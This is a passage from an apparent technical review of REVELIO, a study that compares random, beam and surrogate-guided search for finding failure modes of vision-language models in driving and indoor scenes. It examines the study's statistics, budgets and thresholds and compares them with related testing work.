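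Beam search also stays close to its best findings, and its driving failure modes were usually less varied than guided search's. Concentration alone therefore can't explain why guided search tends to find stronger failures. The weakness each search concentrated on also matters.

Choosing Town02 helped the search find failures. Chaudhary and colleagues calculated a *conditional failure rate* F(c) for each concept c, which is the average failure rate of the sets in the search results that contain c. Town02 has one of the five highest rates in all six of the model configurations they did this for, out of eight in total. Its rate ranges from 33% for Gemini at medium thinking to 98% for Haiku.

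The separate list of the ten worst driving concepts for Gemini at medium thinking omits Town02, although its 33% failure rate would put it first. The list also omits cloudy weather, for which the figures for pairs imply a rate of about 33%. It therefore understates how much of the failure comes from the setting rather than from objects on the road.

A simple check would be to group the top findings by the concepts they share, such as Town02 with distant debris, and retest one set from each group. If guided search's lead shrinks, part of that lead came from finding the same weakness repeatedly. Adding beam search's similarity penalty to the sampler would test the same idea during the search.

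### When an added concept undoes a failure

Beam search can only add concepts to the sets it has kept, and an addition sometimes removes the failure. Chaudhary and colleagues measure how two concepts interact by calculating *lift*:

Lift(A, B) = observed failure rate with both − [F(A) + F(B) − F(A) × F(B)]

The expression in square brackets is the independence baseline, the probability that at least one of two independent causes produces an error. The lift is positive when the pair fails more often than this baseline and negative when it fails less often.

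These are some of the most extreme pairs for Gemini at medium thinking:

| Pair | Observed | Baseline | Lift (points) | Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby container + cone | 5.7% | 39.7% | −34.0 | 7 |
| Distant container + Town02 | 0% | 44.0% | −44.0 | 2 |
| Police officer + Town02 | 0% | 33.3% | −33.3 | 3 |
| Distant debris + emergency vehicle | 55.0% | 38.5% | +16.5 | 4 |
| Tipped glass + standing toddler | 0% | 38.9% | −38.9 | 8 |
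| Upright glass + standing toddler | 35.4% | 21.8% | +13.6 | 13 |

The baseline is too high because F(A) already includes errors caused by other concepts in the same sets, so the formula exaggerates cancelling and understates amplifying. If no concept had any effect and every scene failed 20% of the time, any pair would have a baseline of 36% and a lift of −16 points. About 20% of Gemini's answers were wrong in these driving runs, so a driving pair with no interaction could easily show a lift of this size.

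For beam search, it is more useful to compare a concept's own failure rate with the rate after another concept is added. Sets with a nearby container fail 27.0% of the time, which would mean about nine wrong answers in 35 images, but there were only two in the 35 that also had a cone. Sets with a tipped glass fail 27.5% of the time, which would mean 11 wrong answers in 40 images, but there were none in the 40 that also had a standing toddler. The second drop in particular is hard to attribute to chance, even though Chaudhary and colleagues picked out the most extreme pairs. Adding a concept can therefore undo a failure, so a search that keeps extending the same set will sometimes waste queries.

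Most of the other driving pairs were tested on only two to four sets, or 10 to 20 images, so their failure rates are unreliable. For example, distant debris combined with the modifier "far" failed only 5% of the time over four sets, against a baseline of 41.8%. But the debris was already 15 to 25 metres away, so adding "far" changes nothing unless it moved some other object in the scene.

The Town02 pairs also have a competing explanation. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that the town's appearance biases Gemini towards "continue", and that an obvious cue such as a police officer or a red light overrides the bias. But judging from their figures, Gemini almost never failed on sets with an officer and failed only about 4% of the time on sets with a red light, so it may handle these cues well in any town. The officer probably also makes an emergency stop the right answer, in which case the scene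 no longer tests how Gemini responds to the town or the debris.

It is less clear that guided search benefits much from being free to choose any set of concepts. Its linear surrogate can't represent one concept cancelling another's effect, so it would not predict that a cone makes a nearby container less of a problem. The failures it found for Gemini at medium thinking also look much like what beam search would produce, since four of the top five add one concept to Town02 and distant debris.

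The freedom to abandon a set may have mattered more for reaching Town02. A result on a large set changes the weights of all its parts, so guided search can drop the parts that contribute little and combine the rest with something else. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the score arrives one step late, so it shows only whether the previous step was good. Only a method that can step back can use that information. To test this in REVELIO, one could let beam search remove or swap a concept within the same budget. If its retest rates then matched guided search's, the freedom to abandon a set would be enough to explain guided search's advantage.

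### How much credit belongs to the warm-up?

Guided search keeps the failure modes found during its beam search warm-up, so some of its strongest failures may come from beam search. On driving scenes, giving half the budget to beam search worked better than giving it all or none, which suggests that both phases contribute.

The sizes of the published concept sets suggest which phase of guided search found them. If the warm-up followed the printed procedure on driving scenes, it would test about 20 single concepts and then 80 pairs, so any set of three concepts would have to come from the surrogate phase. Of the 40 driving sets listed for guided search, 15 have three concepts, including four of the five for Gemini at medium thinking. The warm-up may therefore have found the combination of Town02 and distant debris, and the surrogate may then have produced the variants. This evidence is only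 suggestive, because beam search's published sets contain more concepts than the printed procedure should allow.

Chaudhary and colleagues could settle much of this without new queries by reporting which half of each run produced each failure mode. A stricter test would follow the same warm-up with 100 randomly chosen sets. Any advantage guided search still had over that baseline would come from the surrogate.

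### Does the model miss the hazard or misjudge it?

To find out what the searches exploit, Chaudhary and colleagues tested whether the models could see the concepts in the scenes they got wrong. Before the usual question, they placed two true-or-false statements about each concept, one claiming that it was present (for example, that a cyclist was directly ahead) and the other that it was absent. The *recognition rate* is the share of these statements that the model judged correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

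The table shows some of the driving results for Gemini at medium thinking, from a pool of 398 sets tested by beam search and guided search:

| Concept | Recognition rate | Failure rate of sets containing it | Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby container | 97.6% | 27.0% | 92 |
| Green light | 94.7% | 22.4% | 17 |
| Distant container | 92.6% | 15.6% | 68 |
| Distant debris | 53.0% | 24.4% | 122 |
| Cone | 50.8% | 17.3% | 59 |
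| Distant barrier | 38.5% | 24.5% | 53 |
| Intersection ahead | 20.9% | 27.0% | 46 |

Gemini almost always identified the nearby container when asked about it, but still answered wrongly in more than a quarter of the scenes that contained one. In one such scene, with a distant barrier and cloudy skies, its answer was to slow down for the barrier, without accounting for the container. Chaudhary and colleagues classify the container errors as reasoning failures. They classify the intersection errors as recognition failures because Gemini usually answered that there was no intersection. The car is 11 to 25 metres from the intersection in these scenes, so the intersection may also be hard to see in the image.

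They conclude that Gemini's failures divide roughly equally between reasoning, recognition and a mixture of the two, but applying their own cutoffs to their ten concepts gives five cases of reasoning, four mixed and one of recognition. They count recognition of at least 70% as high and at most 30% as low, yet they label the distant container (92.6%) and the cyclist (85.4%) as mixed. These two concepts also have failure rates below the average for these runs, so there is little evidence that they cause errors.

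The true-or-false statements may overstate how well the models detect objects, since a statement about a container indicates where to look. A rate near 50% also doesn't show that the model detected the object half the time, because a model that accepted both statements every time would get the same score. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty et al., 2026) found a strong tendency to answer yes regardless of the image in some of its driving tests. Some models gave confident driving advice with no image.

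Other work supports the distinction between missing a hazard and misjudging it. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) examines the internal activations of small VLMs. In some cases the visual information never reached the model's last layer, while in others the model answered wrongly even though the information was there. Objects quickly became harder to detect in the activations as their distance increased, which fits Gemini's poor recognition of distant debris and barriers. Size seems to matter too, since Gemini recognised the large container at the same distance. In *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), a benchmark of 500 road images from Bangladesh, the three open models tested did not always make sound defensive-driving decisions when they recognised the general type of hazard.

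These results suggest why a surrogate with one weight per concept can work on driving scenes. If Gemini often misses distant debris, it will make mistakes in most scenes where the debris determines the right answer, whatever the weather. A reasoning weakness can be just as general. Haiku recognises most driving concepts but still fails on at least 80% of the sets for most of them. The surrogate can use either kind of weakness, because it relies only on a concept coinciding with errors in many different scenes.

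A tester could separate the two causes by describing the hazard in the prompt, for example "There is debris on the road 20 metres ahead." If the errors disappear, the model had probably failed to detect the debris. If they remain, the model chooses the wrong response to it.

### Why does beam search find more failures indoors?

Chaudhary and colleagues report that beam search found more indoor failure modes but don't explain why. The published results point to three likely causes.

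Indoor errors are rare, so the surrogate has little to learn from. In the guided run on Gemini at low thinking, only 18 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, and the surrogate had 33 concept weights to estimate. Every guided driving run had at least 212 wrong answers. Beam search can work with less information. Once it finds a failing set, it tries many extensions of that set, and adding an irrelevant object often leaves the failure in place.

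Set size also matters. If the sampler only considers sets of up to three concepts, as its published findings suggest, that limit would exclude 23 of the 40 indoor sets listed for beam search but only 7 of the 40 driving sets. Haiku doesn't fit the pattern, since guided search found more indoor failure modes on it even though four of beam search's top five sets have at least four concepts.

Indoor failures also depend more on particular combinations. The models usually recognise the objects: Gemini at medium thinking scored 99.8% on the tipped glass, 98.6% on the running child and 92.7% on the covered outlet. What matters is how the objects combine, as these failure rates for the same model show:

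| | Upright glass | Tipped glass |
|---|---|---|
| Standing toddler | 35.4% | 0% |
| Barefoot child on a clean floor | 0% | about 24–59% |

The last figure is an estimate. The pair isn't in the published lists of the highest and lowest lifts, so if those lists are complete, its failure rate is in that range.

No set of concept weights can reproduce this table. If each glass and each child added a fixed amount to the failure rate, the two diagonals would have the same total, but one adds up to zero and the other to at least 59%. The averages come from sets that also differ in other ways, but a gap this large is a serious problem for a linear surrogate.

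The rules that assign questions probably cause part of this pattern. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the failures with an upright glass and a toddler to overcaution, where the model reports danger in a safe scene. If the glass tips over, the matching rule probably describes a real hazard, and the same cautious answer becomes correct. The failure rate could then drop from 35% to zero without any change in the model's behaviour. With the barefoot child, the conflicting descriptions of a clean floor and pooled water may produce the opposite pattern.

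A tester could ask the same question about every version of a scene and score each question separately. If the concept weights then predict failures better, the changing questions were making them less accurate. Letting the sampler choose sets of up to five concepts would show how much of beam search's lead comes from using larger sets.

None of this fully explains why guided search's indoor findings held up better on the retest. Guided search is unlikely to have found better candidates, because its surrogate had few errors to learn from and its runs usually had a lower share of wrong answers than beam search's. Its smaller concept sets may have helped. The listed indoor sets average 2.6 concepts for guided search and 3.7 for beam search, and an image generator with fewer descriptions to follow has fewer chances to leave something out or draw a contradiction. Repeating the retest with beam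 search limited to three concepts would show whether set size alone explains the difference.

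## How does the way the budget is spent change the ranking?

On driving scenes, guided search beat beam search with both five and ten images per set, regardless of beam search's shortlist size. On indoor scenes with five images per set, beam search led with a shortlist of five and tied with guided search with a shortlist of ten. Guided search led indoors with ten images per set.

These results are for one model, Gemini 3 Flash at medium thinking. Chaudhary and colleagues changed one setting at a time and kept the budget at 1,000 queries. They report one value per setting and no repeated runs.

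| Search | Driving PFM (%) | Driving MFR (%) | Indoor PFM (%) | Indoor MFR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, width 1 | 0.5 | 14.4 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Beam, width 5 (default) | 6.5 | 18.0 | 24.7 | 19.0 |
| Beam, width 10 | 6.0 | 16.3 | 10.1 | 7.5 |
| Beam, width 5, ten images per set | 2.0 | 12.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Guided (default) | 10.5 | 23.0 | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| Guided, ten images per set | 4.5 | 16.2 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

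### Two counts of the same indoor failures

The default indoor PFMs in this table, 24.7% for beam search and 10.0% for guided search, conflict with the 13.2% and 4.5% in the main comparison, probably because the counting rule changed. If PFM and MFR describe the same sets, two other indoor runs show that the indoor PFMs in this table must include sets below the 60% threshold. The guided run with ten images per set has a PFM of 6%, or six failure modes in 100 sets. At a 60% threshold, these would require at least 36 wrong answers, but the run had only 33. The width-1 run has a PFM of 5.7%, which would require an MFR of at least 3.4%, but its MFR is 3.0%. Counting two wrong answers out of five as a failure mode would fit all the five-image figures.

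The indoor PFMs in the table can therefore be compared with each other but not with the main results. On the looser count, beam search with width 10 scores 10.1% and guided search scores 10.0%. Comparing that 10.1% with guided search's 4.5% in the main results would wrongly suggest that beam search still has a twofold lead.

Beam search leads the default indoor comparison on either count. But this is the largest indoor win in the study, and its size depends on an undocumented rule. Which method wins also depends on the search settings, so beam search's indoor lead on this model is tentative.

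### Shortlist width and warm-up

Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that 5 is the best width. In their view, a search of width 1 commits too early to one path, and a search of width 10 spreads its queries over too many paths.

On driving scenes, the evidence against width 1 is reasonable. The width-1 search found one failure mode, fewer than the three from random sampling, although its MFR was higher. It also couldn't have spent the whole 200-set budget under the published procedure, which allows at most 30 + 29 + 28 + 27 + 26 = 140 driving sets at that width. Widths 5 and 10 are practically tied, at 13 and 12 failure modes. A near tie would be expected under the published procedure, because both searches start with the same single concepts and then extend the same five best ones, so roughly the first 165 of their 200 sets would be identical.

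The indoor differences are much larger, but luck may explain part of them. Gemini got only 1.8% of the random indoor queries wrong, so most single concepts probably caused no errors in five images. Several concepts on the first shortlist would then be tied at zero errors, and a single error or an arbitrary tie-break could determine which kitchen scenes the search explores.

Guided search was also tested with beam search warm-ups of 0, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 queries. A 1,000-query warm-up uses the whole budget and leaves nothing for the surrogate, so the method is just beam search. The best warm-up was 500 queries on driving scenes and 1,000 on indoor scenes. The explanation given is that a short warm-up leaves the surrogate with too little data, while a long one commits the search to beam search's choices.

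The default of 500 may slightly favor guided search in the main driving result for Gemini at medium thinking, because the same model and scenes were used to justify that setting. The other configurations at least partly avoid this problem, and guided search led on all of them.

### More sets or more images per set?

With a fixed budget, every extra image for one set is an image that another set doesn't get. Suppose that 2% of the sets in a pool fail 80% of the time, 30% fail 20% of the time, and the rest never fail. Random sampling with 1,000 queries would give these results on average:

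| Images per set | Sets tested | Real failure modes reported | Milder sets reported by luck | MFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 7.6% |
| 10 | 100 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 7.6% |
| 20 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 7.6% |

Using ten images removes nearly all the false alarms but halves the number of real failure modes found. The MFR stays the same because extra images make an average more precise without raising or lowering it.

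Chaudhary and colleagues found that both PFM and MFR fell in every comparison when they went from five images to ten, and they attribute this to more reliable estimates. Better estimates can lower PFM by removing sets that scored high by chance, but they can't lower MFR if the search tests the same sets. Beam search's indoor MFR fell from 19.0% to 0.7%, so the ten-image search must have tested different sets, unless something else in the set-up changed.

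Stopping earlier probably explains part of the drop in MFR. Beam search starts with single concepts and concentrates on failures as it goes, so halving the number of sets cuts off the part of the run where errors should be most common. On driving scenes, the MFR fell by about a third for both searches, which fits this account. Calculating the MFR for the first 100 sets of the five-image run would check this without new queries.

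The indoor beam run with ten images seems to have had another problem. It produced only 7 wrong answers in 1,000 queries, compared with 18 for random sampling. The default run's top findings combine a tipped glass with a barefoot child, and beam search can reach that pair only if one of the two concepts makes the first shortlist. If neither did, the search may have spent its shorter run extending harmless scenes. With ten images, guided search found six failure modes and beam search found none, but this gap may be due more to one unlucky beam run than to a difference between the two methods.

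The invented pool leaves out the risk that a few misleading early results send an adaptive search in the wrong direction. *CADAQUES* (2026) calls this "incumbent capture". In its tests, a strategy that narrowed its search as the budget ran down failed in five of ten campaigns, while random search failed in one. A tester may therefore want more than five images for the few early results that set the search's direction.

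The total budget could also change the ranking, but REVELIO's published comparison uses only 1,000 queries. *Which Optimizer, At What Budget?* (2026) found that the best method for software engineering problems changed as the budget grew. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026), choosing tests by their past failure rate recovered 66.5% of the achievable impact-weighted failures after 50 trials, compared with 23.9% for random choice. After 700 trials, the figures were 99.9% and 82.4%. The gap narrowed because the study had only 824 recorded trials to choose from. REVELIO's 200 sets are far from covering all possible combinations, so this effect would not narrow the gap between its search methods at moderately larger budgets.

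### Changing the failure threshold

Raising the threshold reduces the number of failure modes every strategy finds. Chaudhary and colleagues report that at higher thresholds guided search finds the most on driving scenes and beam search finds the most indoors, so the main ranking doesn't depend on the 60% threshold.

With five images per set, every threshold above 60% and up to 80% requires four wrong answers, so the curves have to be flat there whatever the data. The flatness they cite as a sign of stability is therefore not evidence of it. The only informative comparison between 60% and 80% is between three wrong answers and four. Just below that range, the indoor count may be quite unstable. If the 24.7% does include sets with two wrong answers, accepting them raises beam search's total from 23 to 43.

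Averaging over several thresholds makes a comparison less dependent on any one of them. *Where World Models Break* (2026) compares its own search with one guided by a Gaussian process, using repeated runs of 64 queries. At one fixed threshold, its search succeeded in 54.7% of runs and the Gaussian process search in 40.6%, a gap that could be chance (p = 0.061). Averaged over 16 thresholds set in advance, the rates were 57.2% and 47.4%, and the evidence of a difference was much stronger (p = 0.004). REVELIO would need more than its five images per set to gain much from averaging, because five images allow few distinct thresholds.

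### Spending extra images on borderline sets

A tester can vary the number of images per set. If three wrong answers out of five count as a failure mode, the program can stop after three wrong or three right answers, because the remaining images can't change the result. A set that never fails then needs three images, and one that fails 20% of the time needs 3.6 on average. This would help random sampling most, since it tests more harmless scenes than the other two strategies. Guided search and beam search use each set's failure rate to choose the next set, and stopping early makes that rate less precise.

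The tester can then spend the savings on sets that look bad. In the invented pool, 1,000 queries would cover 175 sets with five images each, plus 20 new images for each of the six or so that reach the threshold. This would confirm 3.3 real failure modes with almost no false alarms, whereas giving every set ten images would confirm 1.9 real failure modes.

Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, worked out a more general rule. A tester has a list of options with unknown averages and a fixed number of tests, and must decide which averages lie above a threshold τ. Their algorithm, APT, tests every option once. After that it always tests the option with the smallest value of

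Bᵢ = √Tᵢ × (|μ̂ᵢ − τ| + ε),

where Tᵢ is the number of tests of option i so far, μ̂ᵢ is its measured average, and ε is a margin around the threshold within which mistakes don't matter. The value is small for an option that is close to the threshold or has had few tests.

Suppose four concept sets have had five images each, with τ = 0.6 and ε = 0.1:

| Wrong answers out of 5 | Distance from threshold | B |
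|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.12 |

The next image goes to the set with three wrong answers. If its measured rate stayed at 60%, it would take another 40 images before the set with two wrong answers received one. With ε = 0.2, it would take 15.

Locatelli and colleagues measure the difficulty of the whole problem by

H = Σᵢ 1 / (|μᵢ − τ| + ε)²,

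where μᵢ is the true average. At ε = 0.1, one set exactly at the threshold adds as much to H as 49 sets that never fail. They prove that, with enough tests T, APT's chance of misclassifying any option outside the margin shrinks exponentially in T/H, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the exponent. In simulations with ten yes-or-no options and 500 tests, only methods that knew the problem's difficulty in advance did better. Equal allocation is best when all the options are about equally hard to classify, which is unlikely in REVELIO, where many scenes almost never fail and a few nearly always do.

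APT can't replace the search, because it needs a fixed list and tests everything on it at least once. A tester could use it to choose which of the 200 tested sets get more images. *LinearAPT* (2024) addresses the same fixed-budget problem for linear models, which are closer to REVELIO's surrogate, with its one weight per concept. Whether either method is worthwhile depends on the tester's aim. Certifying which scenes exceed a limit requires resolving the borderline sets, but finding the worst failures doesn't.

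### What "equal budget" leaves out

All three strategies need the same list of concepts, validity rules, labelling rules and 1,000 images, none of which is included in the query count. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge the manual work as their main limitation, but argue that REVELIO needs dozens of concepts, while a standard benchmark needs thousands of annotated samples. This work matters when comparing REVELIO with a different kind of test, but it doesn't affect the ranking of the three strategies.

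The methods differ in waiting time. Random sampling could send all 1,000 queries at once, and beam search could send a whole level. Guided search as published has to wait for each set's five answers before it chooses the next set. Fitting the surrogate should take little time, because it involves at most 200 results and about 30 weights. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), a study of failures in AI meeting assistants, found that running its adaptive search one step at a time took much longer and had no significant effect on the share of tests that found a failure. It also reports the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) per finding, so that a search that uses many tokens for planning can't look more efficient than it is. *CADAQUES* goes further and counts the planner's usage against the same budget as the experiments.

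The query count needs a clear rule for which evaluations to include. *Generalized Disjunctive Programming with Derivative-Free Configuration Search* (2026) charges every evaluation to the budget, including the initial ones and repeats of the same configuration. A similar statement for REVELIO would settle whether the indoor beam runs with fewer than 200 sets stopped early or lost some of their results.

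Tuning probably accounts for the largest difference in queries between the strategies, because random sampling has hardly any settings to tune. Tuning width, warm-up, images per set and kernel as in the published experiments would take at least 16 runs beyond the defaults, or about 16,000 queries. Those runs also find failures, and the settings can be reused for many models, so tuning may add few queries per model. But the same settings may not work in a new domain, since different warm-ups worked best for driving and indoor scenes. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that results varied more across settings than across repeated runs in 92% of its combinations of algorithm and dataset. Among the best quarter of settings, the two varied by similar amounts.

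### How many runs would settle the ranking?

Few studies of search methods repeat their runs often enough to tell whether one method is better than another or only did better by chance. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested how much this matters for systems in which a language model repeatedly improves its solutions to a mathematical problem. They compared 30 set-ups, which differ in how they choose the earlier solution to build on, across 12 combinations of model and problem. Within each combination, they gave every set-up the same budget and ran it five times. They then compared the best of those five runs with the best of five runs drawn from a pool of 30 or 100 baseline runs.

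Gupta and colleagues found no fixed set-up that was reliably better than the simple baseline, but they ran each one only five times, so they can't rule out real differences. The most successful set-up usually builds on the best solution so far, but 20% of the time it picks from all the earlier ones. Its advantage over the baseline had a p-value of 0.023, below the usual 0.05 threshold, but this rose to 0.678 after correcting for the number of set-ups tested. The full version of OpenEvolve, a more elaborate system, ranked last.

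Their result doesn't carry over directly to REVELIO. They scored the best solution from five runs, which depends heavily on rare successes, while PFM averages over about 200 sets and should vary less. But Chaudhary and colleagues chose among several widths, warm-ups and kernels with one reported run each, so some of their preferred settings may have been lucky.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, gives a way to estimate how many runs a comparison needs. With a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per method, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. On driving scenes with Gemini at medium thinking, guided search beats beam search by 4 points of PFM. If the 200 sets in a run were independent, the standard deviation between runs would be about 2 points,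 and four runs of each search would be enough to detect that lead. If luck early in a run doubled the standard deviation to 4 points, each search would need 16 runs. Nobody has published the actual standard deviation between REVELIO runs.

If the aim is to find failures rather than to rank methods, not all of those runs need to be completed. Gupta and colleagues found that a run's score halfway through predicted its final score well. They therefore started 12 runs with various set-ups and kept five after the first quarter, two at the halfway point and one after three quarters, which used the same budget as five full runs. The average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.54% for five full runs of different set-ups and 82.49% for five runs of one set-up picked at random. A tester could try the same with REVELIO by starting several short searches from different concepts and continuing those that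 find the most errors. This would also reduce the chance of spending the whole budget on one bad shortlist.

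## Do other studies of guided and random search agree?

In most other studies, a search that learns from earlier results also finds more failures than random testing, and its relative lead is again largest where failures are rare. But random testing did as well or better in several smaller experiments. There is very little evidence outside REVELIO on how beam search compares with a fitted statistical model. Because the studies test different systems with different search methods, they can support the pattern in REVELIO's results but not its numbers.

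### A genetic search on in-car scenes

The closest comparison on VLMs is *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*. Its tool, ISU-Test, searches for pictures of a car's interior that a VLM describes wrongly. A renderer builds each picture from a list of features, such as the driver's expression, whether the seat belt is fastened and which way a child seat faces. ISU-Test starts with random scenes and keeps those that produced the worst answers. It then makes new scenes by changing single features of the old ones or mixing the features of two scenes.

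This is a *genetic algorithm* with no surrogate model, so it resembles beam search more than guided search. However, it can change or remove any part of a scene, whereas REVELIO's beam search can only add to one.

In the question-answering test, the VLM answers a fixed set of questions about twelve features. Each correct answer adds 0.05 or 0.10 to a score with a maximum of 1.0. Under the strictest rule, any mistake counts as a failure. Lower thresholds allow some mistakes, so at 0.8 a test counts as a failure only if the model loses about a fifth of the marks. The table gives the percentage of tests that failed, first for ISU-Test and then for random testing.

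| Threshold | GPT-5-Chat | Gemini 2.5 Flash | BMW prototype | BMW's lighter prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (any mistake) | 88.2 / 71.7 | 60.0 / 38.2 | 66.5 / 37.2 | 61.7 / 30.0 |
| 0.9 | 46.5 / 18.7 | 29.7 / 4.2 | 32.7 / 12.2 | 23.2 / 6.3 |
| 0.8 | 10.5 / 1.8 | 15.2 / 1.5 | 20.8 / 5.7 | 14.2 / 2.3 |
| 0.7 | 3.8 / 0.0 | 1.7 / 0.0 | 5.0 / 0.2 | 2.5 / 0.0 |

The headline claim of a tenfold higher failure rate comes from Gemini at a threshold of 0.8, where ISU-Test found about 86 failures per run and random testing found about 8. When any mistake counts as a failure, ISU-Test's failure rate on Gemini is only 1.6 times that of random testing. REVELIO's driving results follow the same pattern, with large ratios on models that rarely fail and small ratios on models that often fail. A fifth model, the small open MoonDream2, failed every test at the top three thresholds under both methods,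 so neither method could outperform the other there.

The averages are all consistent with six runs per method, and most of the leads in the table are several times the spread between runs, so in this respect the evidence is better than REVELIO's single runs. The budgets are less equal, though. ISU-Test ran 3% to 43% more tests than random testing in question answering and 45% to 76% more in captioning, perhaps because the methods shared a time limit rather than a query limit. Extra tests don't directly raise a percentage, but a search that improves as it goes benefits from a longer run.

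In the captioning test, the VLM describes the scene freely, and the program compares its text with a reference caption made from a template. At thresholds of 0.9 and above, every caption counts as a failure under both methods, because no model words its description exactly like the template. Lower thresholds are more informative. On Gemini at a threshold of 0.6, 19.3% of ISU-Test's scenes failed, compared with 4.0% of the random ones, the roughly fivefold difference the paper reports. Some of these failures may still be differences in wording rather than mistakes about the scene.

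MoonDream2 is again an exception. Random testing was slightly ahead on its captions at 0.6 (54.5% to 53.7%) and 0.5 (13.3% to 12.8%), but results varied between runs by far more than these gaps. The paper reports 11 wins for ISU-Test in the 12 captioning comparisons from 0.8 down to 0.5, but its table shows nine wins, one tie and two losses. It also describes all the differences as statistically significant with large effects, which can't be true where both methods score 100%.

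### Variety in the in-car failures

REVELIO's random runs had the most varied failure modes. ISU-Test usually scored higher than random testing on variety, but the two studies measure different kinds of variety. ISU-Test's evaluation groups failing scenes into clusters of similar pictures. *Coverage* is the share of clusters in which a method found at least one failure, and *entropy* measures how evenly its failures are spread over the clusters.

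In question answering, ISU-Test and random testing both covered all or nearly all the clusters. In captioning, ISU-Test covered 86% of the clusters for Gemini and 83% for GPT-5-Chat, while random testing covered 24% and 38%. ISU-Test had higher entropy in six of the eight comparisons, and both exceptions were on MoonDream2.

Coverage rises with the number of failures found, because each new failure may land in an empty cluster. REVELIO's diversity score is an average, so it doesn't rise with the number of failures. A search can therefore easily beat random sampling on coverage and lose on diversity. Of the two, coverage is closer to what a developer wants to know.

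ISU-Test has a second objective that rewards scenes for differing from earlier ones. Its results therefore come from searching for both errors and variety, whereas REVELIO's surrogate phase doesn't search for variety.

Unlike REVELIO, the study checked its rendered scenes against real ones. Three people rebuilt 53 of the scenes in a real car, using a doll for the baby, and gave pictures of both versions to BMW's lighter prototype. Its answers about individual features were both right or both wrong 89% of the time. This is encouraging for rendered tests. But the prototype probably got most features right in both versions, so the 89% doesn't measure what share of the failures would recur in a real car.

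### Questioners trained by reinforcement learning

*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* keeps the images fixed and searches for questions. A questioner VLM writes two questions about a photograph, the target model answers them, and a third model judges whether each question is valid and each answer correct. The questioner is rewarded when the target gets a valid question wrong, and training makes rewarded kinds of question more likely. The reward is smaller if the question resembles earlier successful ones about the same photograph, or if it begins with the same words as many others.

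The experiments use 1,000 photographs. In the main comparison, a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, is both questioner and target. The baseline closest to REVELIO's random sampling, though not equivalent to it, is an untrained questioner that doesn't react to the target's answers.

| Questioner | Valid questions answered wrongly | Variety of question openings | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2% | 0.30 | 109 |
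| ConMe (asks again after seeing the first answers) | 39.9% | 0.30 | 107 |
| Fine-tuned on its own successes, five rounds | 38.4% | 0.19 | 103 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 0.53 | 126 |
| Reinforcement learning without the variety rewards | 66.7% | 0.16 | 108 |

Reinforcement learning raised the failure rate by half over the untrained questioner's. Without the variety rewards (last row), the failure rate rose to two in three, but the questioner kept reusing a few templates such as "How many" and tested 18 fewer skills. A high failure rate alone can therefore come from finding the same weakness repeatedly, which is also a concern with REVELIO's driving results for guided search.

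The study also compared reinforcement learning with repeated fine-tuning on six pairings of questioner and target, and reinforcement learning produced a higher target failure rate in all six. The gap doesn't grow steadily with target size, although the paper describes it as widening for larger targets. With the smaller questioner, it was 9 points on the 3B target, 16 on the 7B and 6 on the 8B. The comparison gives one figure per method, with no spread between training runs. The automatic judge agreed with human raters on only 75% of the answers they checked.

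The main obstacle to including such a method in REVELIO's comparison is the number of queries it needs. The trained questioner covered 4,559 more skill combinations than a questioner fine-tuned on existing benchmarks. Each question counts towards one combination, so the trained questioner must have asked more than 4,559 questions, over four times REVELIO's budget. Training probably used many more, because the algorithm compares several attempts at the same photograph. With eight attempts of two questions each, for example, 1,000 queries would cover only 62 photographs.

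This is a good reason to leave the method out of a test limited to 1,000 calls to a commercial model. It matters less to a developer who runs a small model locally, where queries are cheap and the questioner can keep improving. The results would also be hard to compare, because this method finds difficult questions about existing photographs, while REVELIO finds scenes that make one standard question difficult.

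*Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (2024) also uses reinforcement learning, but to search over concepts directly. It trains a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns to predict the reward of each possible action. The reward rises with the probability of failure. In the "macroscopic" version, each action is a complete combination of concept values. In the "microscopic" version, the actions are small steps that narrow the search to one region of the space. Running this method with REVELIO's concept lists and budget would compare reinforcement learning with beam search and guided search more fairly than using a trained questioner would.

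### Quality-diversity search for robot models

*Quality-diversity search* builds variety into its objective by dividing the possible outcomes into cells and trying to find the worst failure in each cell, instead of the worst failures overall. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models that take images and an instruction and output robot movements. Its method, Q-DEG, changes 25 numbers that describe a simulated scene, including object positions, lighting, colours and the camera's position.

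For each scene, the robot model makes four attempts at the task. Q-DEG then places the scene in one of 10,000 cells according to the model's internal activations at the start of the attempt, which Zhao and colleagues treat as its first impression of the scene. The search tries to maximise

Σ over cells of the highest failure rate found in that cell.

Three near-identical scenes that each have a 75% failure rate would share a cell and add 0.75 to this total, while three scenes in different cells that each have a 50% failure rate would add 1.5.

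Four attempts allow only a few possible failure rates, so scenes often tie. REVELIO has the same problem with its five images. To deal with this, Q-DEG gives each cell a threshold t that starts at zero. A scene with failure rate P earns a reward of P − t, and the threshold then moves a tenth of the way towards P if P is higher. If every scene found in a cell fails 75% of the time, the first earns 0.75, the second 0.675 and the eleventh about 0.26. The search can keep working in a productive cell for a while, but the falling reward increasingly favours other cells.

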